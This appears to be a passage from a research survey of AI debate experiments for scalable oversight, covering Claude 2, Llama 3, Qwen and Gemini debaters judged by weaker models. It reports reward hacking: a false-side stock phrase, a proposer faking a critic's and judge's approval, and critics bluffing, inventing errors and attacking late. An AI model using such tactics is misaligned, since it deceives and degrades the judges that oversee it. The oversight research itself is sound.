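In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues went further by letting both debaters choose what to defend. In their version of proposer-critic debate, the critic decides whether it agrees with the proposer's solution, and each then argues for its own view. Both are copies of one strong model, and a weaker model judges them. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge can see the whole task, so the critic's role is to help check the answer, not to find hidden evidence. The researchers used 976 programming problems and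 120 visual grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), all of which software can grade.

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge that approved everything would score well on accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculate an F1 score,

2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of those verdicts that are right and *R* is the share of cases deserving that verdict that get it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

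Elasky and colleagues described the same experiments in a post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and added olympiad-style maths problems to the post in June. The macro-F1 scores below include scores for a judge that sees the task and solution but no arguments.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
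| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

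On the puzzles and code, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen models on code shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same. In the three pairings where debate helped, it did so mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions, while they rejected correct ones about as often as under consultancy. Plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points.

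Michael worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because a judge can score higher by giving a more even mix of verdicts, even if those verdicts are random. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen models on code. Random judges with the same mix of verdicts would have differed by about one point, so the mix explains little of the 14-point gain.

The maths results show that consultancy can be a weak baseline even when nobody has to defend a rejected answer. All three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence of its solution than when they saw the solution alone. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by six points but was no better than showing the judge the solution alone. With the larger Qwen models on maths, debate beat consultancy by about 15 points but the solution alone by only five. Debate's three large gains on puzzles and code persist against either baseline.

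#### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for what predicts which pairings benefit. All of the strong models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone couldn't explain why only some pairings did. The researchers compared how well the critic told right solutions from wrong ones with how well the judge did so without any arguments. In the two unsuccessful code pairings, the critic had essentially no advantage. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate came within three points of the critic's. The scores in the table imply that those critics were between 12 and 22 points ahead of the unaided judges.

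The judge also has to check what the critic claims. In the successful pairings, 91% to 100% of correct verdicts after full debates showed the judge doing its own checking. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% in consultancy but 31% in debate, where it tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 67% in consultancy and 53% in debate. With only five pairings, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general capability, and they call the explanation a hypothesis.

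*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each outcome. One programming task is to build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's code treated the task as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and approved the code. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from attaching every other point directly to the root. With *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the code would try to build a tree that can't exist, because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the code.

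In the other example, gpt-oss-120B wrote code that failed when the input was zero, and the critic correctly identified the problem. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, although the code contained no such rule. It then confidently rejected the criticism.

Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict in the successful pairings on puzzles and code. The verdict was the same in 94% to 99% of cases whether the judge saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening message. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals may still be useful in training. A critic that decides honestly whether it agrees also needs a rebuttal less than one whose lie has been exposed.

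### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

Michael read the results and objected that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate", calling it a grader with some scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. They plan to train models both in this format and in a zero-sum one.

Comparing debate with open consultancy answers one objection to earlier experiments, since debate's lead can't come from assigning the consultant answers it would not have chosen. On puzzles and code, the best pairings still gain about as much over open consultancy as debate gained over assigned consultancy in some earlier studies. Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) report a similar result in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*. When their two expert models disagreed, each defended its own answer before a third model acting as judge. Debate consistently beat single-expert baselines on all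 six tasks.

The model defending the false answer in such debates is sincerely mistaken, so it argues at full strength but doesn't look for ways to mislead the judge. The judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of their critics, so a developer could have used the critic's opinion directly and got labels of about the same quality. That would be safe only with a critic the developer already trusts. The judge's purpose is to catch untrustworthy critics, and these experiments didn't include any.

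The closest evidence comes from critics that made honest mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that Qwen3.5-35B's recall as a judge was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, since critics make more mistakes on those, and the judge and critic may also share blind spots because they belong to the same model family. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly just accepted the critic's opinion, even though their prompt told it to check the solution for itself. The high rates of checking in their transcripts don't contradict this, because they measured those rates only for verdicts that turned out to be correct.

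Prompting a model to defend whatever it believes won't produce an opponent determined to mislead. Researchers would have to train one by rewarding it for winning on an assigned side or for convincing the judge of an answer it chose.

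## Debaters trained to win on assigned sides

When researchers train a debater on assigned sides, one model argues for both answers to every question, and the judge's confidence in each answer is the reward for defending it. The model practises defending the false answer as often as the correct one. Conceding earns a low reward, so training should make concessions rare. Because the reward comes from the judge, the debater can train on questions whose answers nobody knows.

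Irving and colleagues expected the difficulty of self-play to adjust to the debaters' skill. At first Alice only has to beat a weak Bob, and as she improves, Bob has to improve to keep up. With assigned sides, when one debater presents better evidence for the correct answer, the debater assigned the false answer has to get better at explaining it away. Judge accuracy can then rise or fall, depending on which side improves more.

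### Claude 2, with one speech each

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes an experiment that trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 on QuALITY questions. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because the models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. In the new experiment, each debater wrote a single speech without seeing its opponent's, though it could still anticipate the most obvious objections.

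Before any training, Radhakrishnan checked that the model could write reasonable arguments for both answers, and looked out for refusals to defend the false one. The results were good enough to go ahead. Training on a question then went as follows:

1. Two copies of the debater each wrote an argument for one of the two answers. They could quote the hidden story, and software checked the quotations.
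2. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, read both arguments and gave each answer a logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability.
3. The argument for answer A earned the judge's logit for A minus its logit for B. The argument for B earned the same number with the opposite sign.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO updated the debater's weights using both arguments and both rewards.

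If the judge gives answer A a probability *p* and answer B the rest, the reward for A is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

At 90% confidence, that is about 2.2 for A and −2.2 for B. At 99%, it is 4.6 and −4.6, so a winning debater still gains a lot by making a confident judge almost certain. The first runs added a reward for general writing quality, but further experiments showed the debater learned much the same without it.

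A losing speech always gets a negative reward here, even if it was the best possible defence of a bad answer. PPO normally compares each reward with a predicted reward, so it can still reinforce a false-side speech that lost by less than predicted.

Debaters from later in training had higher Elo ratings, and best-of-N selection raised the ratings further. Radhakrishnan plots separate ratings for the correct and false sides but doesn't give the numbers. After reading about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, Radhakrishnan concluded that the debater was learning to find the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

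In one debate by the strongest version, the question is where a character called Dan takes another, Blote, in a flying machine. The correct answer is a prison, and the false one is a time machine factory. The false side quotes a directory listing for "Time, Incorporated", Dan's assurance that the company makes its machines there, and Blote's remark on arrival that this must be the assembly area. It leaves out the barred door they passed through on the way in. The correct side quotes the passage about the door, in which Dan says that this is where "they do time". The false side's quotations were all verified, but the software marked the one about the door as unverified, as it did even for small copying errors, and the judge had been told not to trust unverified quotations.

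#### Which model improved

Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to the training questions. The plan was for a judge to learn to weigh arguments on questions with known answers, then judge debates on new tasks with its weights frozen. On 500 held-out questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%.

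Each of these figures averages over debaters of every strength, so the 4.6-point rise shows that the judge got better at using the arguments, not that trained debaters wrote more helpful ones. For a given judge, Radhakrishnan found no strong trend between accuracy and debater Elo, and suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show one. The lack of a strong trend also suggests that the model improved about as much at defending false answers as correct ones.

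Accuracy depended heavily on the difference in strength between the two debaters. The judge was 73.1% accurate when the debaters were equally strong. By the Elo formula, this means that arguing for the true answer was worth about 174 points, so the judge would do no better than chance if the debater arguing for the false answer were 174 points stronger. The judge from step 50 handled unequal debaters better than the untrained judge did. A prompted model that argues half-heartedly for false answers gives the true side the stronger debater, and these results suggest that this could raise accuracy considerably.

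#### A stock phrase on the false side

In a reply to a comment on the post, Radhakrishnan explains that in early runs, before the judge was also being trained, the debater found an easier way to win by opening its arguments for false answers with the same formula. It would say that the other answer might look correct at first glance, but the passage supports this one better. The judge favored this phrase regardless of the evidence that followed.

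This was reward hacking, and the debater used the phrase mainly when arguing for the false answer, so it must often have been able to tell which answer was false. The habit stopped being a problem once the judge trained alongside the debater. One likely reason is that a judge trained on the correct answers can learn to treat the phrase as a sign of a false answer. That would also raise the judge's accuracy without anyone exposing an error.

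### Llama 3, with pairs of speeches

Arnesen and colleagues trained a much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with a context window long enough for a whole QuALITY story. Debates lasted two rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each. The model had to defend the correct answer exactly half of the time, which the researchers describe as a way of engineering misalignment.

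The original model was a poor debater. In one transcript, both sides greet an "esteemed judge" and neither quotes the story. One side argues that a woman can't be ready for marriage because she cares so much about punctuality. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They used 564 speeches from human debates collected by Michael and colleagues, and 2,010 GPT-4-Turbo speeches from Khan and colleagues, who had selected each as the best of 32 drafts. Every debate has two sides, so about half of these speeches defended a false answer. Before it received any reward, the model had imitated over a thousand such speeches, written by practised people or a stronger model.

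The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned to reproduce the verdicts and confidence of the human judges in the same two studies. About 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. The researchers fine-tuned it partly because the ordinary GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The judge's weights then stayed fixed while the debaters trained.

#### The loss function

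For the main stage of training, Arnesen and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to write the better one. For a response *y*, let

*d*(*y*) = log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives to *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability it gave before this stage. The model's implied preference for *y*₁ over *y*₂ is

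*Q* = σ(β(*d*(*y*₁) − *d*(*y*₂))),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability, and β, set to 0.5 here, controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. Before training, *Q* is 1/2 for every pair. Ordinary DPO pushes it towards 1 if *y*₁ is the better response, whether *y*₁ is much better or only slightly better.

A judge who gives probabilities provides more information than that. If the judge's confidence in the debater's answer is *r*₁ after one speech and *r*₂ after the other, the modified version aims for

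*P* = σ(γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

with γ set to 7. Two speeches that leave the judge at 70% and 50% give a target of 0.80, while 52% and 50% give only 0.53. The loss is the cross-entropy between target and preference,

−*P* log *Q* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *Q*),

which is smallest when *Q* equals *P*. A small additional term makes the model more likely to write the better speech. In a trial run, this version beat ordinary DPO, and it won 58% to 59% of debates against versions that used the logarithm of the judge's confidence or the log-odds.

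#### Why both speeches defend the same answer

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer to the same question. If one defended the correct answer and the other the false one, the first would often win simply because it had the better case, and the model would learn little about how to argue. A speech that leaves the judge 20% confident in a false answer, when its alternative would have left the judge 10% confident, still loses the debate, but it beats the alternative by as much as a speech that gets 80% instead of 70%. The model can therefore learn from defending false answers even when it has no realistic chance of winning.

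To produce the pairs, one debater writes two opening speeches, which splits the debate into two branches. In each branch it writes two closing speeches, making four complete debates. Each closing speech's score is the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, and each opening gets the average score of the two closings in its branch. If the closings score 40% and 30% in the first branch and 24% and 20% in the second, the openings score 35% and 22%. This gives three pairs to learn from, one of openings and two of closings.

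Training can thus reward an opening for helping the debater later on, unlike the best-of-N method that Khan and colleagues used. In each of two training rounds, Arnesen and colleagues collected three pairs for each side of 1,252 questions, or about 15,000 pairs across both rounds.

### How much each side gained

The researchers tested the debaters on 433 other questions. The fully trained model beat the model that had only imitated transcripts in 82.5% of their contests. Judges were four percentage points more accurate when the fully trained model debated itself than when the imitation-only model did (*p* < 10⁻⁶).

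They also trained consultants by the same method, rewarding them for convincing the judge without an opponent. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at the start of training and about half the time at the end, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend and averaged 68%.

Arnesen and colleagues had every pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the results, so they report no separate ratings for correct and false answers. Their figures do allow a rough estimate, and it is easiest for consultancy. With *c* and *f* again standing for how often the judge believes truthful and false consultants, an accuracy of 68% means that

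(*c* + 1 − *f*)/2 = 0.68,

so *c* is 36 points higher than *f*. At the start their average was 36%, which makes *c* 54% and *f* 18%. By the end the average was about 50%, which makes *c* 68% and *f* 32%. Both sides gained 14 points, and the trained consultant got away with false answers almost twice as often as before.

For debate, a win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. Accuracy averaged 77% over training. If it rose, for example, from 75% to 79%, the truth advantage grew from 191 points to 230. If training also added 270 points on average, the correct side gained about 290 and the false side about 250.

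The 270 figure is probably too high, because averaging over swapped sides makes the better debater win more reliably. But both sides would still have gained if the total were smaller. For example, if the average gain were 100 points, the correct side would have gained 120 and the false side 80.

Training therefore seems to have made the model much better at defending false answers, as people worried about prompted debaters would expect. Judge accuracy rose anyway because the model improved slightly more at defending correct answers.

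#### Questions on which the debater preferred the false answer

In an appendix, Arnesen and colleagues come close to separating what the debater believed from what was true. They let the model that had only been trained to imitate transcripts choose which answer to defend on each question, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. They then compared judge accuracy on the questions where it chose correctly with accuracy on those where it didn't, averaging over all stages of training.

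| Protocol | All questions | Model preferred the correct answer | Model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

The researchers devised the two middle protocols as stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately scores a consultancy for each answer, and the researchers combine the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

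Judge accuracy was 65.7% on questions where the debater preferred the false answer. It should have been below 50% if the judge had been relying on the debater to argue weakly for answers it didn't believe. Accuracy also rose with debater skill on both groups of questions.

These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation, where *q* was how much easier the correct answer is to defend and *b* was the bonus for defending what the model believes. Accuracies of 82.5% and 65.7% correspond to truth advantages of 269 and 113 points, so

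*q* + *b* = 269 and *q* − *b* = 113,

which makes *q* 191 and *b* 78. The true bonus may be smaller, because questions that fool the model are probably harder for any honest debater. It may also be larger, because the model had learned to defend answers rather than to find the right one, so its choice is an unreliable guide to what it believed. Still, most of the truth advantage in this study seems to have come from the answers themselves.

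### Better evidence, but little refutation

The trained debaters mainly got better at using evidence. Their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the model they started from. Trained consultants quoted 70% less, although the amount varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first.

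Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same speeches. The win rates it gave debaters at different stages of training correlated at 0.98 with those from the original judge, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The debaters had evidently learned to write speeches that persuade other judges too, while the consultants had partly adapted to the original judge's quirks.

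Refutation did little to improve the judge's accuracy. Scoring both answers separately raised accuracy by four points over single consultancy, and letting the judge compare the speeches side by side added another three. Letting the debaters read and answer each other added only two more. The judge was also just as accurate when each debater gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each gave two. Elasky and colleagues later found that rebuttals made little difference for stronger prompted models too.

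The transcripts suggest why. In one, two fully trained debaters argue about whether a man wants to marry his girlfriend permanently or only live with her for a while. One debater accuses the other of inventing a quotation, then gives what it calls the real wording, which is identical. The software had verified the quotation both times.

An opponent may still have helped during training. In both a one-speech debate and a one-speech double consultancy, the judge sees two speeches written independently. The models differ only in how they were rewarded. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for this format, and the debaters and consultants started out equal. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, and all the differences were significant except those with the final consultant. Claims without evidence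 probably look worse next to a speech that has some, so debate training discourages them.

However, these debaters refuted very little, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that lies are easier to refute than to tell. The gain shows that practice helps a model find quotations and that the hidden stories contain better quotations for correct answers. On questions that no quotation can settle, the honest side would have to rely on refutation.

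### The trend compared with best-of-N

Training didn't reverse the upward trend in judge accuracy that Khan and colleagues had found with best-of-N. The trend was flat in Radhakrishnan's study and rose modestly in the study by Arnesen and colleagues. The slopes aren't comparable because the studies used different judges, models and numbers of rounds, but rewarding the false side for winning didn't make the judge less accurate in either training study.

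The trend did change for consultancy, from falling under best-of-N to flat under training. This is more likely due to the judge than to the training method, because the judge in the best-of-N experiments believed consultants almost automatically, and Arnesen and colleagues had trained theirs not to.

Their upward trend also starts with a model that had already been trained to imitate human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, so any reluctance to defend false answers had probably gone by then. If accuracy fell as that reluctance disappeared, it fell before the first measurement. The four-point gain shows the effect of further training on a model already willing to argue for false answers, but prompted studies are harder to interpret without knowing what happens as an honest assistant becomes willing to do so. Radhakrishnan's debaters came from an assistant model and only had to pass a check that they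 would argue for both answers, so that experiment may cover more of that change. Its flat trend would fit an early loss in accuracy that later gains cancelled out, but the two studies differ in too many ways for this to be more than a guess.

Both studies trained their debaters only lightly. Radhakrishnan's strongest debater trained for 50 steps. Arnesen and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, and their loss function penalised large departures from the starting model. Such light training was unlikely to produce a strategy as elaborate as an obfuscated argument, and Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models might still find one.

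The debaters weren't more capable than their judges either, except that they could read the story. GPT-4-Turbo is far stronger than the small Llama debater and could probably detect many lies that would fool a judge at the debater's own level. Both studies used only reading-comprehension questions. As one next step, Radhakrishnan suggested testing debate on the assumption that the debaters are already scheming against their human supervisors.

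Training on assigned sides also leaves out part of the original proposal. The model learns to defend whatever answer it is given, so the reward doesn't train it to produce correct answers itself, and a developer who wants an answer still has to run the debate and ask the judge. Kenton and colleagues later trained a model that writes its own solutions, so the judge's verdict could change the model's answers as well as its arguments.

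## Reinforcement learning with a proposer and a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their training experiment, which used proposer-critic debate on maths problems. A weaker model judged whether the proposer's final answer was right.

The researchers compared training with a proposer and a critic to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a judge model in place of the human rater. In their RLAIF baseline, the judge read only the solution, and its verdict was the reward. A model trained against the same judge for long enough tends to learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. The researchers wanted to know whether a critic could prevent this kind of reward hacking. They chose problems similar to those in an American contest for strong school students because software can check the final answers. They kept the correct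 answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results.

### A reward for finding fault

The proposer and critic were one model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their prompts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon surpassed the judge, so for most of training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

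The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share *r* of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. For example, if six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

The proposer defended its own solution rather than an assigned answer. But the critic always earned more when the judge doubted the solution, so its reward favoured arguing for the false side whenever the solution was right. At the best point in training, about three quarters of the solutions were right, so the critic was on the false side in about three quarters of debates, compared with half for a debater in the QuALITY experiments.

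In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, comparing it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth of the case. As in the 2018 proposal, a developer would use only the proposer's first message after training, and they want that message to survive the toughest objections available.

They add that two models that were already misaligned might collude to fool the judge instead of trying to beat each other. The plan is to start with a model that isn't yet inclined to collude and keep it that way through training.

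### Accuracy with and without a critic

The researchers also trained the model directly on the correct answers, to see how much it could improve with a perfect judge. They then compared each method's best accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

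Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because they treat several solutions to the same problem as independent. They also trained on correct answers only once, so the 45% depends heavily on a single run.

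More importantly, without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed steady. The researchers could find the baseline's peak because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, and would probably end up with a model whose accuracy was well below 72.6%.

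To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Suppose a share *s* of solutions is correct, and the judge accepts correct solutions with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. It then accepts a share *q* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* of all solutions, and

MCC = (*a* − *b*) √(*s*(1 − *s*)/(*q*(1 − *q*))).

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong solutions equally often has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75% of solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 98% of correct solutions (*a*) and 80% of wrong ones (*b*) gives the right verdict 78.5% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.32. A judge with *a* = 90% and *b* = 30% is right 85% of the time and has an MCC of 0.60. On average, the proposer gains *a* − *b* by getting the answer right. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily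 without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

A transcript from the baseline shows what the proposer had learned. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first. Each of letters 1 to 7 is then either in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the older letters. Each set of *k* older letters in the pile therefore allows *k* + 2 orders instead of one, for a total of 704.

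After its mistake, the proposer wrote an imaginary review in which a critic approved each step and the judge was satisfied. It declared that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name in the prompts). The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions impersonated the judge or the critic in this way. Over the training run, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial.

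With a real critic, the proposer still took shortcuts, but it didn't develop these tricks. In one debate, it had to find the smallest value of a product and answered about 15.86. The critic objected that no positive numbers could produce that value, because an equation that needed three real solutions had only one at that point. The objection was correct, since the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge worked through the objection and rejected the solution.

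### Instructions that training overrode

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, even though its usual prompt instructed it to confirm a solution if it found no serious flaw. That prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. Another version instructed the critic to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct.

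Critics trained with either prompt ended up behaving the same way. They pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or hadn't justified, and they quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts, but rarely most of them. In one late debate, the proposer correctly found that an unknown had to be 64 or 1/4. The critic called the solution wrong and accused the proposer of contradicting itself over a special case, but the judge noted that the proposer had handled that case properly.

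Kenton and colleagues don't report how often critics conceded, and only one of their four main debate runs used the attacking prompt. The result is still plausible, since a critic that concedes gives up most of its reward. The result means that a prompted critic can be a poor guide to how the same model will behave after training. The untrained critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues, which did not examine the effects of training, resemble the DeepMind critic only as it was at the start of training.

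#### Proposers told to give wrong answers

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem in private, then writing a convincing solution with a subtle error that changed the final answer. At first the model obeyed, but it usually did so badly. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." In another, asked for the smallest number that met a certain condition, it tried five cases, reported that none of them worked, and gave the answer 1024 without explanation. The correct answer was 4096.

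Later in training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with the ordinary prompt, both with and without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. They call this a relatively mild test because the deception came only from a prompt, and a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop so easily.

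One deceptive instruction did continue to affect behaviour during training. In some debates before a weakened judge, the prompt also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. This critic was still inventing arithmetic errors late in training. The reward already favours attacking correct solutions, so training did not discourage that half of the instruction. The judge became less reliable, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates with ordinary prompts.

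#### Why the critic had to train too

In preliminary experiments, the DeepMind team tried debate with a critic whose weights stayed fixed. This did no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment had suggested that an ordinary prompted critic might be enough. The results may differ because a proposer in training can keep changing until it finds what a fixed critic misses. The DeepMind team gives no figures for its preliminary experiments, so they are weaker evidence than its main result.

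To see how long each side kept improving, the researchers matched proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and the researchers saw no clear sign of strategies cycling. This check is weaker than the one Buhl and colleagues suggested, in which one debater's weights stay fixed while the other trains against it, because opponents from the same run may all have missed the same winning strategy.

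### Word limits and invented errors

The first runs did not limit the length of critiques. The critic began writing much longer messages and soon won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy fell sharply. The critic had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments.

If the critic wins so often that the judge rejects nearly every answer, the proposer learns very little, because *a* and *b* are both close to zero and a right answer earns hardly more than a wrong one. To prevent this, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. With the 150-word limit, the critic still became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

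Kenton and colleagues think the critic's advantage comes from moving second. It can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack. They see some benefit in this because it holds solutions to a high standard. They are less happy with the critiques, many of which used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. A word limit may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. With current models, they expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

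The critic behaved worst when the judge was weakest. In one set of experiments, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and kept its replies under fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The critic then mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about copying errors. In the QuALITY experiments, software caught invented quotations, and the same check would be easy to add here, but software that could also catch every false claim of a mathematical error would make the judge unnecessary.

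Debate still helped this judge. Its verdicts stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one, and longer still when the proposer could reply to the critique. With a reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it did under the ordinary judge without a reply. Allowing a reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. The replies were not well reasoned, though, because the proposer answered the critic's capitals and accusations with its own.

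### Why true criticism was hard to learn

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, so the researchers tested whether the model could do better. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers to set its reward. In one version, the critic earned its reward by correctly saying whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned the reward only if the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument, and it improved slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution but had much more trouble persuading the judge.

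Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have relied too heavily on its first impression. The scoring rule probably made the judge's task harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Once the critic exposed such a step, the judge could no longer rely on the solution and might have to work out the answer alone. In the theory of debate, a weak judge can settle a large dispute by checking one step, but under this scoring rule that wasn't always enough.

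An ordinary critic has an easier job, because it never has to defend a correct solution and can exploit the judge's blind spots. If bluffs earn rewards faster than sound objections, training will favour bluffs. Arnesen and colleagues predicted that debates between better models would lead to more accurate verdicts as long as the models' skill at refutation kept up with their general skill at arguing. The second critic's slow progress suggests that skill at refutation may not keep up.

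### An experiment in which the critic fooled the judge

A smaller project ran a similar experiment at about the same time with openly available models. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions. The proposer's accuracy rose more during training with a critic than without one, but less than when the model trained on correct answers.

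However, in debates with four turns, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In some debates it agreed with the proposer in its first message, then attacked the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The critic also began to sway a stronger judge, which was the same model as the debaters, but more gradually.

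The proposer improved under such a judge because training compared several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn three times as much reward on average, so training continues to favour them even though the judge rejects most of them. If the critic became good enough to remove this difference, the proposer would stop learning.

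In the DeepMind baseline, the proposer hacked the judge by persuading it to accept wrong solutions, whereas in the smaller project the critic persuaded the judge to reject correct ones. A developer who wants only good solutions might tolerate the second problem for a while, but one who also wants to rely on the judge's verdicts or the critic's honesty couldn't.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to the choice of problems. Before training, Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge most solutions correctly. They think this is why the other team had to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model still had a lot to learn in both roles. They also used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the weights.

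This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the DeepMind critic also dominated the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In the smaller project, the critic could write several times as much, and in the four-turn debates it spoke twice. Critique length may have mattered as much as problem difficulty. The smaller project has only one reported run of each version, so its results can't separate these causes.

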